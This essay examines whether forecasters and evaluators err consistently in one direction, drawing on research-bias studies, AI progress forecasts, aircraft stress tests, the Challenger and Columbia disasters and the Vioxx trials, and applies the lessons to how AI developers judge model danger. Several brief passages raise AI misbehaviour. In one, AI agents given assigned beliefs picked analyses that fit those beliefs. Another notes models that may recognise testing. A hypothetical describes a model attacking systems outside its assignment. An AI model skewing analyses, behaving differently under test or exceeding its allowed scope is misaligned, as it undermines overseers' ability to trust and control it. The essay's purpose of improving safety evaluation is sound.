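*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) appeared to find a link between researchers' views and their results. It used an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy and then analysed whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reported that pro-immigration teams found more positive effects and anti-immigration teams more negative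 ones. Other researchers in the experiment rated the methods and gave lower scores to teams with strong views on either side.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the study's published numbers but found a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Once they corrected the error, the study's main finding, a link between ideology and results, was no longer statistically significant. The commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* suggests that the study may even have shown the opposite of what it claimed, that there was no detectable bias. That goes too far if it means that the researchers were unbiased, because a non-significant result is also compatible with a modest bias.

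Even a robust link between the researchers' views and their results would have been hard to interpret. Those views were not randomly assigned, and a researcher may favour immigration partly because of earlier evidence about its effects. The study could not have shown whether researchers reached a result because they wanted it or because they had reasons to expect it.

Researchers can randomly assign beliefs to AI systems. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents beliefs and asked them to analyse data. The agents tried various analyses and tended to select final ones that matched their assigned beliefs. A developer that reports the lowest of several danger scores is making the same kind of selection. The paper uses the immigration finding, which is now in doubt, to illustrate the problem in humans, but its experiment does not depend on that finding. An AI agent instructed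 to hold a belief may behave differently from a person who holds one sincerely, so the result is more relevant to developers that use AI to analyse their evaluations than to the psychology of their staff.

Checking each analysis for mistakes may not prevent directional bias. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers had many AI analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data, varying the AI model and the wording of its instructions. A separate AI auditor removed analyses with clear methodological failures. The remaining estimates still ranged from negative to positive, because the analysts had made different but defensible choices of variables and statistical methods. An internal critic who looks only for errors would approve whichever of these analyses the developer preferred.

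## What forecasting records show when errors keep their sign

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of taking a side, but they are brief and the stakes are low. Forecasting records cover real decisions, sometimes with billions of dollars at stake. These forecasters were not randomly assigned to their roles, so their errors are harder to explain, but a long enough record can show whether the errors favour one direction.

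### Separating bias from scatter

Analysts test a forecaster for bias by averaging the signed errors of all the forecasts whose outcomes are known. They then compare this average with the scatter of the errors, because even an unbiased forecaster's errors rarely average exactly zero.

Suppose Ruth and Omar both estimate what percentage of a set of dangerous tasks each of six AI models can complete, and later testing gives the true figures. Their errors are the same sizes, but all of Ruth's are negative.

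| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Errors (percentage points) | −12, −8, −10, −6, −14, −10 | −12, +8, −10, +6, +14, −10 |
| Average size of error | 10 | 10 |
| Mean signed error | −10 | −0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| Standard error of the mean | 1.2 | 4.6 |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. It indicates how far chance alone would typically move the mean. Ruth's mean is more than eight standard errors below zero, so chance is a poor explanation, while Omar's is well within one. Squared errors divide in the same way:

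mean squared error = (mean signed error)² + variance

Both forecasters have a mean squared error of about 107. Bias contributes 100 of this for Ruth and less than 1 for Omar. Ruth's errors are therefore much easier to correct. Adding 10 points to each of her estimates cuts her average error from 10 points to 2, but adding a constant to Omar's estimates would not reduce his average error.

The calculation shows that Ruth is biased but not why. If she works for the developer, one can compare her mean error with that of outside testers who judged the same models. If theirs is −7, people with nothing to gain share most of her bias, and her job might explain only the other 3 points.

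The standard error also assumes that the errors are independent. If a single misunderstanding caused all six of Ruth's errors, they count as one mistake, and the evidence of a lasting bias is much weaker than it looks.

### Cost estimates for public works

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, applied this method to 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, comparing each project's final construction cost with the estimate available when the decision to build was made. Actual costs averaged 28% above the estimate, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The standard error is therefore about 2.4 points, which puts the mean more than 11 standard errors from zero. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

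The researchers could include only projects with usable data, and managers of the worst projects have reason to withhold theirs. A group of Swedish roads less affected by this problem had larger overruns than the other roads, so the true average overrun may be higher than 28%.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors believe the main cause is lying. They argue that honest mistakes would be more evenly split between overestimates and underestimates, and that forecasters would have learned from them, yet estimates became no more accurate over 70 years. They reject optimism as the main cause because a whole profession would be unlikely to stay optimistic for so long. They also cite interviews by Martin Wachs, in which American transit planners admitted they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. But the interviews covered only a few projects, and Flyvbjerg's team does not claim final proof.

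Neither statistical argument is decisive, because governments choose projects partly for their low estimates. As with Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse, the chosen estimates will then tend to be too low even if everyone is honest. Suppose a government picks the project with the lowest estimate from three that would cost the same, and each estimate is independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The lowest estimate will be too low unless all three are too high, which happens only 12.5% of the time. The resulting 87.5% is close to the observed 86%, although governments rarely choose among three interchangeable projects. Experience would not remove the effect as long as the estimates still contained some random error.

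Selection might also help explain the difference between road and rail. The study suggests that rail promoters have more reason to understate costs because their projects often compete for approval, while the US distributes most highway funds by formula. But competition would produce larger overruns among the winning projects even if no promoter altered an estimate.

*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacked the study's methods and called the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy that does not fit how large projects come about. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2018) replied that overruns must be measured from consistent baselines, using all valid data. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) then argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy, people's tendency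 to underestimate what their own plans will cost, also rested on "methodological artifacts".

The size of an overrun depends on the baseline. Promoters object to using the original estimate because projects change after approval. The Los Angeles Blue Line, for example, gained better crossings and pavements, which made it safer but more expensive. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that promoters routinely leave such items out to win approval, and that decision makers need an estimate that allows for them.

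An estimate can also mislead because people misunderstand what it represents. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors in its 1987 share prospectus that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. Investors had mistaken a best case for an average. A developer that treats a test score as a best estimate rather than a lower bound will likewise tend to err in the same direction each time.

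Forecasters can use past overruns to correct new estimates even if nobody knows what caused the overruns. If promoters estimate that a railway will cost $1 billion, the average rail overrun implies an expected cost of $1.45 billion. Assuming that overruns follow a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 38 points, a budget of about $1.77 billion would be enough four times in five. The correction removes the average error but doesn't reduce the variation between projects. It would also stop working if promoters expected it and lowered their estimates to compensate.

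### Forecasts of AI progress

A developer that underestimates what AI can do also underestimates how dangerous it is. Forecasting tournaments record predictions before anyone knows the outcome, so they can show whether people without a developer's interests make the same error.

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. AI did better than either group had expected. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

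| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on the same general improvement in AI, so the errors are not independent. The superforecasters did not underestimate technological progress in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts on that question expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. In both fields, the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. The experts' better record on AI may come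 partly from enthusiasm for their own fields, as well as from knowledge.

In 2025 the Institute started a panel that repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI had found to one of these problems.

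The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared its forecasts with what happened. According to his *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), even the more bullish panellists were too cautious. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions. AI reached 94% by September. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% on that test's hard problems by 2030.

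The panel made errors about revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to repeat its questions, which will help show whether forecasters correct their errors. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeat, a question about AI's overall effect on society by 2040.

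Some forecasters made the opposite error. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI improves extremely quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's creators, calculated in February 2026 that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They later raised this figure to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress on that test, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

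### Outsiders surprised in 2026

Researchers who follow AI closely also underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours a human expert would need. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called the weeks-old forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

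Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar error about software tasks whose results are easy to check. He had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises the estimate to about 20 times.

Greenblatt also seems to have underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast in April, but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, whereas METR estimated in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

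The two figures are not directly comparable because Greenblatt estimated the effect of AI tools, while METR's figure covers acceleration from all causes. METR's result also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so the size of Greenblatt's error is uncertain. But other outsiders were surprised too. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised.

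These admissions are weaker evidence than tournament results, because people who were not surprised have less reason to say so. Mowshowitz, for one, found METR's result unsurprising.

Cotra and Todd describe how forecasters can make such errors innocently. Both had to decide whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and both chose forecasts between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible hedge, but such forecasts will look biased afterwards whichever trend continues. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. A move from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so low early scores make later gains easy to underestimate. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

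### Underestimation without self-interest

If people with no stake in a release also underestimate AI, then a developer that wrongly rules out a danger may simply be making a common mistake. Cotra and Greenblatt's underestimates make this especially plausible, because any professional interest their work gives them is in showing that AI is powerful enough to worry about.

Predictions may also lean one way in climate science, where the forecasters have no product to sell. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists have tended to make their predictions less alarming than the evidence justified. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it to scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. Evaluators trained in the same norms might hesitate to announce that a model is dangerous even if their employer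 would welcome the news.

However, the climate evidence consists of selected cases, and not everyone accepts it. A post on RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argues that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. One example is a 1992 prediction of Arctic ozone loss that did not come true. This explanation could also apply to AI. An evaluator who counts only the abilities a test measured leaves out whatever better elicitation might reveal, and will underestimate the model even without any wish to avoid drama.

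The comparison between developers and outsiders has limits. Tournament participants predicted future progress, whereas a rule-out is a judgment about a model that already exists. Outsiders also lack information about unreleased models, and Mowshowitz notes that the recent acceleration is much clearer when one includes Anthropic's. Developers can see their own unreleased models, so they have less excuse for the same underestimate.

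Company leaders' public forecasts had the opposite bias. Todd found that events they predicted within six months took between six and 18 months. Fast progress is good news for investors, but a high danger score can delay a release, so a company may gain from exaggerating AI in public and underestimating it in a safety evaluation. If a developer did both, a general tendency to underestimate AI would not explain both. But the leaders who make public forecasts usually don't run the evaluations, and each group may sincerely believe its own figures.

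A bias that people have regardless of their interests is no safer than one caused by self-interest. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Removing a conflict of interest would not correct an error that disinterested people also make, but adjusting estimates by their past errors could reduce the bias whatever its cause.

### What a study of developers would need

A signed-error study of developers' safety conclusions would need a complete list of those conclusions, including any that a model was dangerous. If it covered only conclusions that ruled out danger, it would find optimistic errors even if the developer were unbiased, because of the satisficer's curse. Each conclusion would also need a number, such as the probability that the model exceeds the threshold, recorded before anyone knew the outcome. A statement that a threshold has not been crossed is not enough to calculate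 the size of an error.

To establish the outcomes, independent testers would have to retest every model with stronger elicitation, whether or not anyone doubted the original result. Retesting only the models they suspected would also be one-sided checking. People will use a released model with tools that appear later, so the original conclusion needed to allow for those tools. A developer might still object, like the promoters of the Blue Line, that a model with next year's tools is no longer the system it evaluated. The study could settle this in advance by counting whatever testers can get the model to do within, say, a year of release.

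The study would also need people with no stake in the release to judge the same evidence before the retest. Otherwise, researchers could detect a bias but not whether it came from the developer's self-interest or from a general tendency to underestimate AI.

The number of conclusions needed to detect a bias depends on the bias's size relative to the scatter. Under conventional standards (5% significance and 80% power), fewer than 20 independent conclusions would be enough for a bias as pronounced as the one in public works, and about 35 for a bias of half a standard deviation. A developer may reach several conclusions about each model, but the same staff usually reach them with the same tools, so they are not fully independent.

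Outside reviews can supply outcomes one at a time. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risks from Anthropic's July models were low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic made an optimistic error, but one error is not enough to distinguish bias from random scatter.

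## Engineering tests and safety margins

Outcomes are easier to establish in engineering than in AI, because a wing either holds a load or breaks. Engineers also have long experience with safety margins, the extra strength or distance from failure that a design must have beyond its expected load. Engineering records show how manufacturers, regulators and a space agency reacted when a test or flight went worse than planned.

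### The 1.5 rule

An aircraft's limit load is the greatest load its designers expect in service. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the structure must carry this load without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry 1.5 times as much, the ultimate load, for at least three seconds without failing. An airliner designed for manoeuvres of 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 G) must therefore survive 3.75 G. Normal flight involves at most about 1.3 G.

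The extra 50% allows for what the designers don't know, such as an unusually violent gust, a flaw in the metal or a mistake in their calculations. A known weakness uses up part of this allowance and leaves less for these unknowns.

Manufacturers typically demonstrate ultimate strength by fixing an airframe in a rig and bending it. The rules let them use calculation instead of a test only for kinds of structure where "experience has shown this method to be reliable". The table gives the highest load that each of five aircraft reached in such tests.

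| Aircraft | Highest load, as a multiple of limit load | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | 1.54 | Wings broke |
| Boeing 787 | 1.50 | Boeing stopped the test |
| Airbus A400M | 1.50 | Wing passed |
| Boeing 777X | 1.48 | Fuselage split |
| Airbus A380 | 1.45 | Wings ruptured |

*Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*, a Seattle Times investigation carried by AviationPros, is the source for the three Boeing aircraft figures, and FlightGlobal reported the A400M result. Five well-known tests are too few to estimate a failure rate. They also cannot give an average signed error, because a test that stops at 1.5 does not show how much more the structure could have carried.

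The results are close to 1.5 partly because extra strength adds weight. If a manufacturer aims for exactly 1.5 and its calculations are as likely to be too high as too low, it should expect to fail about half its tests. A narrow failure is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, though it shows that the structure does not meet the requirement.

### Two narrow failures

In February 2006, both wings of an A380 test airframe ruptured about 3% below the required load. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes Airbus's head of engineering, Alain Garcia, as saying that production aircraft would need "essentially no modifications". The programme was already six months late, and a much stronger wing would have meant more delay and probably more weight.

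Airbus argued that its computer model had predicted the breaking point to within 3%, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). This was a weaker reason to trust the wing than to trust the model, because Garcia had explained that, after a weight-saving programme, the calculations gave the wing "no margin at ultimate load". With no margin, overestimating the wing's strength by 3% was enough for it to fail. Airbus also noted that production wings would differ slightly from the one it had tested. That could make the test unrepresentative, but this would have been just as true if the wing had passed.

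Airbus soon accepted that the wing needed strengthening. Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International that the company was installing an interim package while it redesigned some components. A forum thread, *A380 modification because of the test results*, reproduces a later article about Airbus's plan to add strips to some stringers, the stiffeners that run along the inside of the wing. On wings it had already built, the strips and their bolts would add 30 kg per aircraft.

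Airbus relied on structural analysis and production changes instead of repeating the test. Flight International quoted the co-chief executive of Airbus's majority owner as saying that the company had "enough elements to prove that the wing is good". According to Airbus, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the findings and approved this approach before approving the modifications themselves. EASA later certified the aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) validated that decision at the same time.

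The 777X came closer to passing. In September 2019, with six FAA observers watching, its fuselage split at 99% of the required load. Within a week, Boeing said it expected no further delay, although it was still looking for the root cause, according to Key.Aero. In November, before completing its detailed analysis, Boeing said its findings so far reinforced that expectation. Photographs obtained by the Seattle Times showed more damage than Boeing had disclosed, including a long tear and a blown-out door. However, both resulted from a smaller failure at the bottom of the fuselage, where compression had buckled the skin.

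An anonymous FAA safety engineer told the newspaper that a failure so close to the target barely counted as one. Boeing could use the measurements from the first 99% of the target to check its computer models, reinforce the weak area, and show by analysis that the reinforcement covered the last 1%. The FAA's spokesman said only that manufacturers had to meet the standards and could choose how. The newspaper did not expect a retest. Boeing had also pressurised the cabin beyond normal levels, which this test doesn't usually require, so the conditions may have been harsher than the rule required.

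In 2019, Boeing expected to deliver the first 777X in 2021, but its *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) describes the first version as still uncertified by the FAA, with deliveries planned for 2027. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* forecasts another delay. The programme has had other problems, including with its engines, so the delays do not show that the 2019 failure was more serious than Boeing thought.

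Both companies accepted the measured strength instead of running the test again and discarding the first score, which is what the developer in the retesting model does. Airbus then added material to the A380 wing, which needed to be about 3.4% stronger. The FAA engineer expected Boeing to do the same for the 777X fuselage, which needed to be about 1.4% stronger.

Relying on analysis still carries some risk. A test that ends at 1.45 shows only the weakest part of the structure, and the next weakest might fail at 1.47. Only a second full test would reveal this directly, but it could destroy another airframe. Extending the results by 1% or 3% is reasonable when instruments have recorded the stresses up to failure. The argument would be much less convincing if the wing had broken at 1.2.

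The A380's safe service since then does little to show whether Airbus was right. A380s have carried passengers since 2007 without losing a wing, but the original wing would probably have survived too, because loads in service should rarely exceed the limit load. The safety margin above that load therefore hides errors in the analysis as well as protecting passengers.

### Challenger and the margin of three

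The space shuttle had no outside regulator like the FAA. NASA set the requirements, judged whether the shuttle met them, and flew it. During Challenger's launch in January 1986, hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had found after earlier flights that hot gas had eroded some of the O-rings.

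On one such flight, in January 1985, the gas eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until engineers cut it a full radius deep. NASA concluded that it had a safety factor of three.

Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and objected to this reasoning in Appendix F of its 1986 report. If engineers design a bridge to bear three times its expected load, the expected load should not damage it at all. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so, in Feynman's words, "erosion was a clue that something was wrong".

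The two ratios measure different things. The aircraft rule compares the load that breaks a structure with the greatest load expected in service, and it also forbids harmful deformation at that expected load. NASA compared the damage that would break a ring with the damage it had seen so far. That ratio measures how much worse the damage would have to get before the ring broke, but it gives no reason to think the damage won't get that bad. NASA did have a formula for predicting erosion, but Feynman pointed out that it came from fitting a curve to data rather than from understanding the process. Some of the measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

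Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended on the night before the launch that NASA wait for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The discussion of temperature had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which hid the danger because damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that three of 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or above had shown damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below.

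### Columbia and the pessimistic model

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which calculates how deeply debris will cut into the tiles that protect a shuttle from the heat of re-entry. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers judged this too pessimistic, because the model had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not allow for the tiles' denser bottom layer. They concluded that the damage would not endanger the shuttle. Columbia broke up on re-entry, and its seven crew members died.

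The engineers had real reasons to discount the prediction, but those reasons came from tests with much smaller debris. Their own presentation put the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches in the test data. Nobody knew whether the model would overestimate or underestimate the damage that far outside the tested range. The engineers' reasons could justify changing "serious damage" to "unknown damage", but not to "no danger".

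Some of the engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The board found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. The fatal damage was to a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge. Crater modeled damage to tile, so even an accurate version would not have assessed that damage. When investigators later fired a similar block of foam at such a panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

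Foam had struck shuttles many times before. The original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could damage the shuttle, but the board found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable images. As with the O-rings, NASA had come to treat a breach of its own requirements as a routine maintenance issue.

### How risky was the shuttle?

Feynman found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

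The shuttles eventually made 135 flights, and two ended in disaster.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| Actual record, 1981 to 2011 | 1 in 68 |
| NASA's later estimate for the early flights | about 1 in 10 |
| NASA's later estimate for the last flights | about 1 in 90 |

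The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right. Two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely, and an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 per flight would fit the record. That range includes the engineers' estimate but excludes the managers'.

The later estimates come from *Shuttle Risk Progression*, which NASA's own risk analysts published in 2011. They estimated the risk of earlier flights, taking into account flaws that NASA had since discovered and fixed. A risk of 1 in 10 would imply 2.5 losses in the first 25 flights, but there was only one. The difference could be chance, since a risk that high would produce one loss or none about 27% of the time, but it does show that the retrospective figure depends on modelling as well as on accidents.

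If that figure is roughly right, the working engineers also underestimated the risk of the early flights, by a factor of about ten. Their error was far smaller than the managers', but in the same direction. The AI forecasters who had nothing to gain from a low estimate also erred in that direction.

The effects of interest and expertise are also hard to separate. For the main engines alone, Feynman reported failure probability estimates of 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, and 1 in 100,000 from management. The manufacturer's engineers knew the engines well but had a stake in their reputation, and three figures are too few to tell which mattered more.

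### How deviance becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger records in detail for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that engineers had repeatedly agreed to treat the O-ring damage as an acceptable risk in the years before the launch. She therefore rejected the explanation that reckless managers had ignored careful engineers.

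Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers found a departure from the design, such as an eroded ring, formally recognised that it increased the risk, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle's safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, and engineers came to expect erosion of that depth. When deeper erosion appeared, they compared it with the new norm rather than with the original design, which had allowed none, so the accepted depth could grow without any single step being large or dishonest.

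Unlike in the retesting model, where each judgment stands alone, each decision in Vaughan's account changes the standard for the next, so a small bias can build up. The successful flights, like the near-misses in Dillon and Tinsley's rover experiment, also provided little evidence of safety. If erosion had a 5% chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, there would still be about a 60% chance of ten successful flights in a row.

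Feynman described one group at NASA that had avoided this drift. The engineers who wrote the shuttle's flight software handed it to a separate team, which tried to find faults as an adversary would. If that team found an error, the engineers treated it as serious and traced its origin, even though it had never affected a flight. They did not count catching the error as evidence of a safety margin.

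### The trouble with hindsight

Both shuttle cases are famous because they ended in disaster. Investigators who work backwards from a crash will usually find a warning that somebody dismissed, but they search less hard for warnings that somebody was right to dismiss.

Suppose engineers accept 1,000 anomalies over the life of a programme, and each has a 0.2% chance of destroying a vehicle. On average, two vehicles will be lost. Investigators will find a dismissed warning behind each loss, although 99.8% of the dismissals did no harm. The programme might still have been too dangerous, because many small risks can add up to a large one. But investigators could not tell from the two accident files how often engineers were wrong to dismiss a warning. They also could not tell whether engineers erred more often towards "safe" than towards "dangerous", because a needless delay causes no accident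 to investigate.

Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had turned out thought the outcome had been more predictable than people who didn't know. Vaughan similarly argues that the Challenger signals that look obvious now were weak, mixed or routine when the engineers received them.

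Some criticisms of NASA survive this objection. The accidents drew attention to faults in its process, but those faults can be shown without relying on the outcome. Feynman's argument about the safety factor would have been just as valid if Challenger had landed safely. The commission's temperature comparison used only data that existed before the launch, and engineers knew during Columbia's flight that the foam was far larger than anything in Crater's test data.

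The aircraft cases are a partial contrast, because they became known through failed tests rather than crashes. They suggest that playing down a bad result can be reasonable when the shortfall is small and the manufacturer still has to correct it.

### What transfers to AI

Airbus and Boeing could argue about how to meet the requirement, but the requirement itself was fixed. Decades before either test, regulators had set the factor of safety at 1.5, and eCFR's *Title 14* still listed the factor-of-safety section in July 2026. An Airbus executive who thought 1.45 was enough could not act on that opinion. AI developers write their own danger thresholds and can change them, so their position is closer to NASA's.

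Load is also measurable in a way that danger is not. A wing that breaks at 1.45 times limit load is 3.3% short of the required 1.5, and engineers can calculate what would close the gap. A model that scores 77% against a danger threshold of 80% is three points below it, but those three points don't correspond to a fixed difference in what the model could help someone do. Nobody knows how far the threshold is from real harm, so a score just under it may leave a wide margin or none.

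Aircraft engineers can replace a test with calculations because they have checked such calculations against many broken structures. Evaluators have no comparable record linking test scores to harm. When they argue that a model's high score would not translate into real ability, they are extrapolating beyond their data much as the Columbia engineers did, and sometimes just as far. Unlike a wing, a model may also recognise that it is being tested.

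Feynman's objection applies even without an outside regulator or a measurable load. If a developer trains a model not to attack systems outside its assignment, and the model still attacks them in a few test runs, the low rate is not a safety factor. The training was supposed to prevent the behaviour, and until someone understands why it failed, the developer cannot rule out a higher rate under other conditions. The attacks may turn out to be an artefact of the test, but the developer cannot infer that from the absence of harm.

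## Drug trials and science: the lean measured, and what pre-registration changed

Drug makers, like AI developers, test their own products. But to get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Researchers can therefore compare what the company filed with what doctors read in journals. In 2005, leading medical journals also began refusing to publish trials not registered in advance. This change provides some evidence on whether pre-registration reduces bias.

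### Rofecoxib and the protective comparison drug

Merck developed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, as a painkiller that would be easier on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. It worked by blocking the enzyme COX-2. Some researchers worried about its effect on the heart before any large trial had produced results. According to *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, earlier studies suggested that drugs that block COX-2 reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which helps protect blood vessels.

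In 2000, Merck's VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut. But patients taking it had five times as many heart attacks, as *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports. For cardiovascular events of all kinds, *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives a relative risk of 2.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.39 to 4.06.

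The trial's authors suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does, by making blood less likely to clot. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out that VIGOR could not settle the question because it had no placebo group. The trial measured only the left side of this equation:

rofecoxib risk / naproxen risk = (rofecoxib risk / placebo risk) × (placebo risk / naproxen risk)

If rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 58% of cardiovascular events (1 − 1/2.37) and 80% of heart attacks. Aspirin prevents only about a quarter of serious vascular events in people at high risk, but at the lower end of the confidence interval, naproxen would have needed to prevent only 28% of cardiovascular events. Naproxen's protective effect could therefore have explained the whole difference between the two drugs, but the best estimate made that unlikely.

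The explanation also weakened VIGOR's favorable result. Drugs that reduce clotting make stomach bleeding more likely. If naproxen reduced clotting unusually strongly, some of rofecoxib's advantage came from the choice of comparison drug, and rofecoxib might have looked less impressive against other painkillers.

APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps, gave 2,586 people either rofecoxib or a placebo. There were 46 thrombotic events (caused by blood clots) in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group, a relative risk of 1.92 after allowing for time in the trial. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. The difference between the groups became statistically significant only after 18 months, but this does not show that the drug was safe until then, because a trial with few early events can easily miss early harm.

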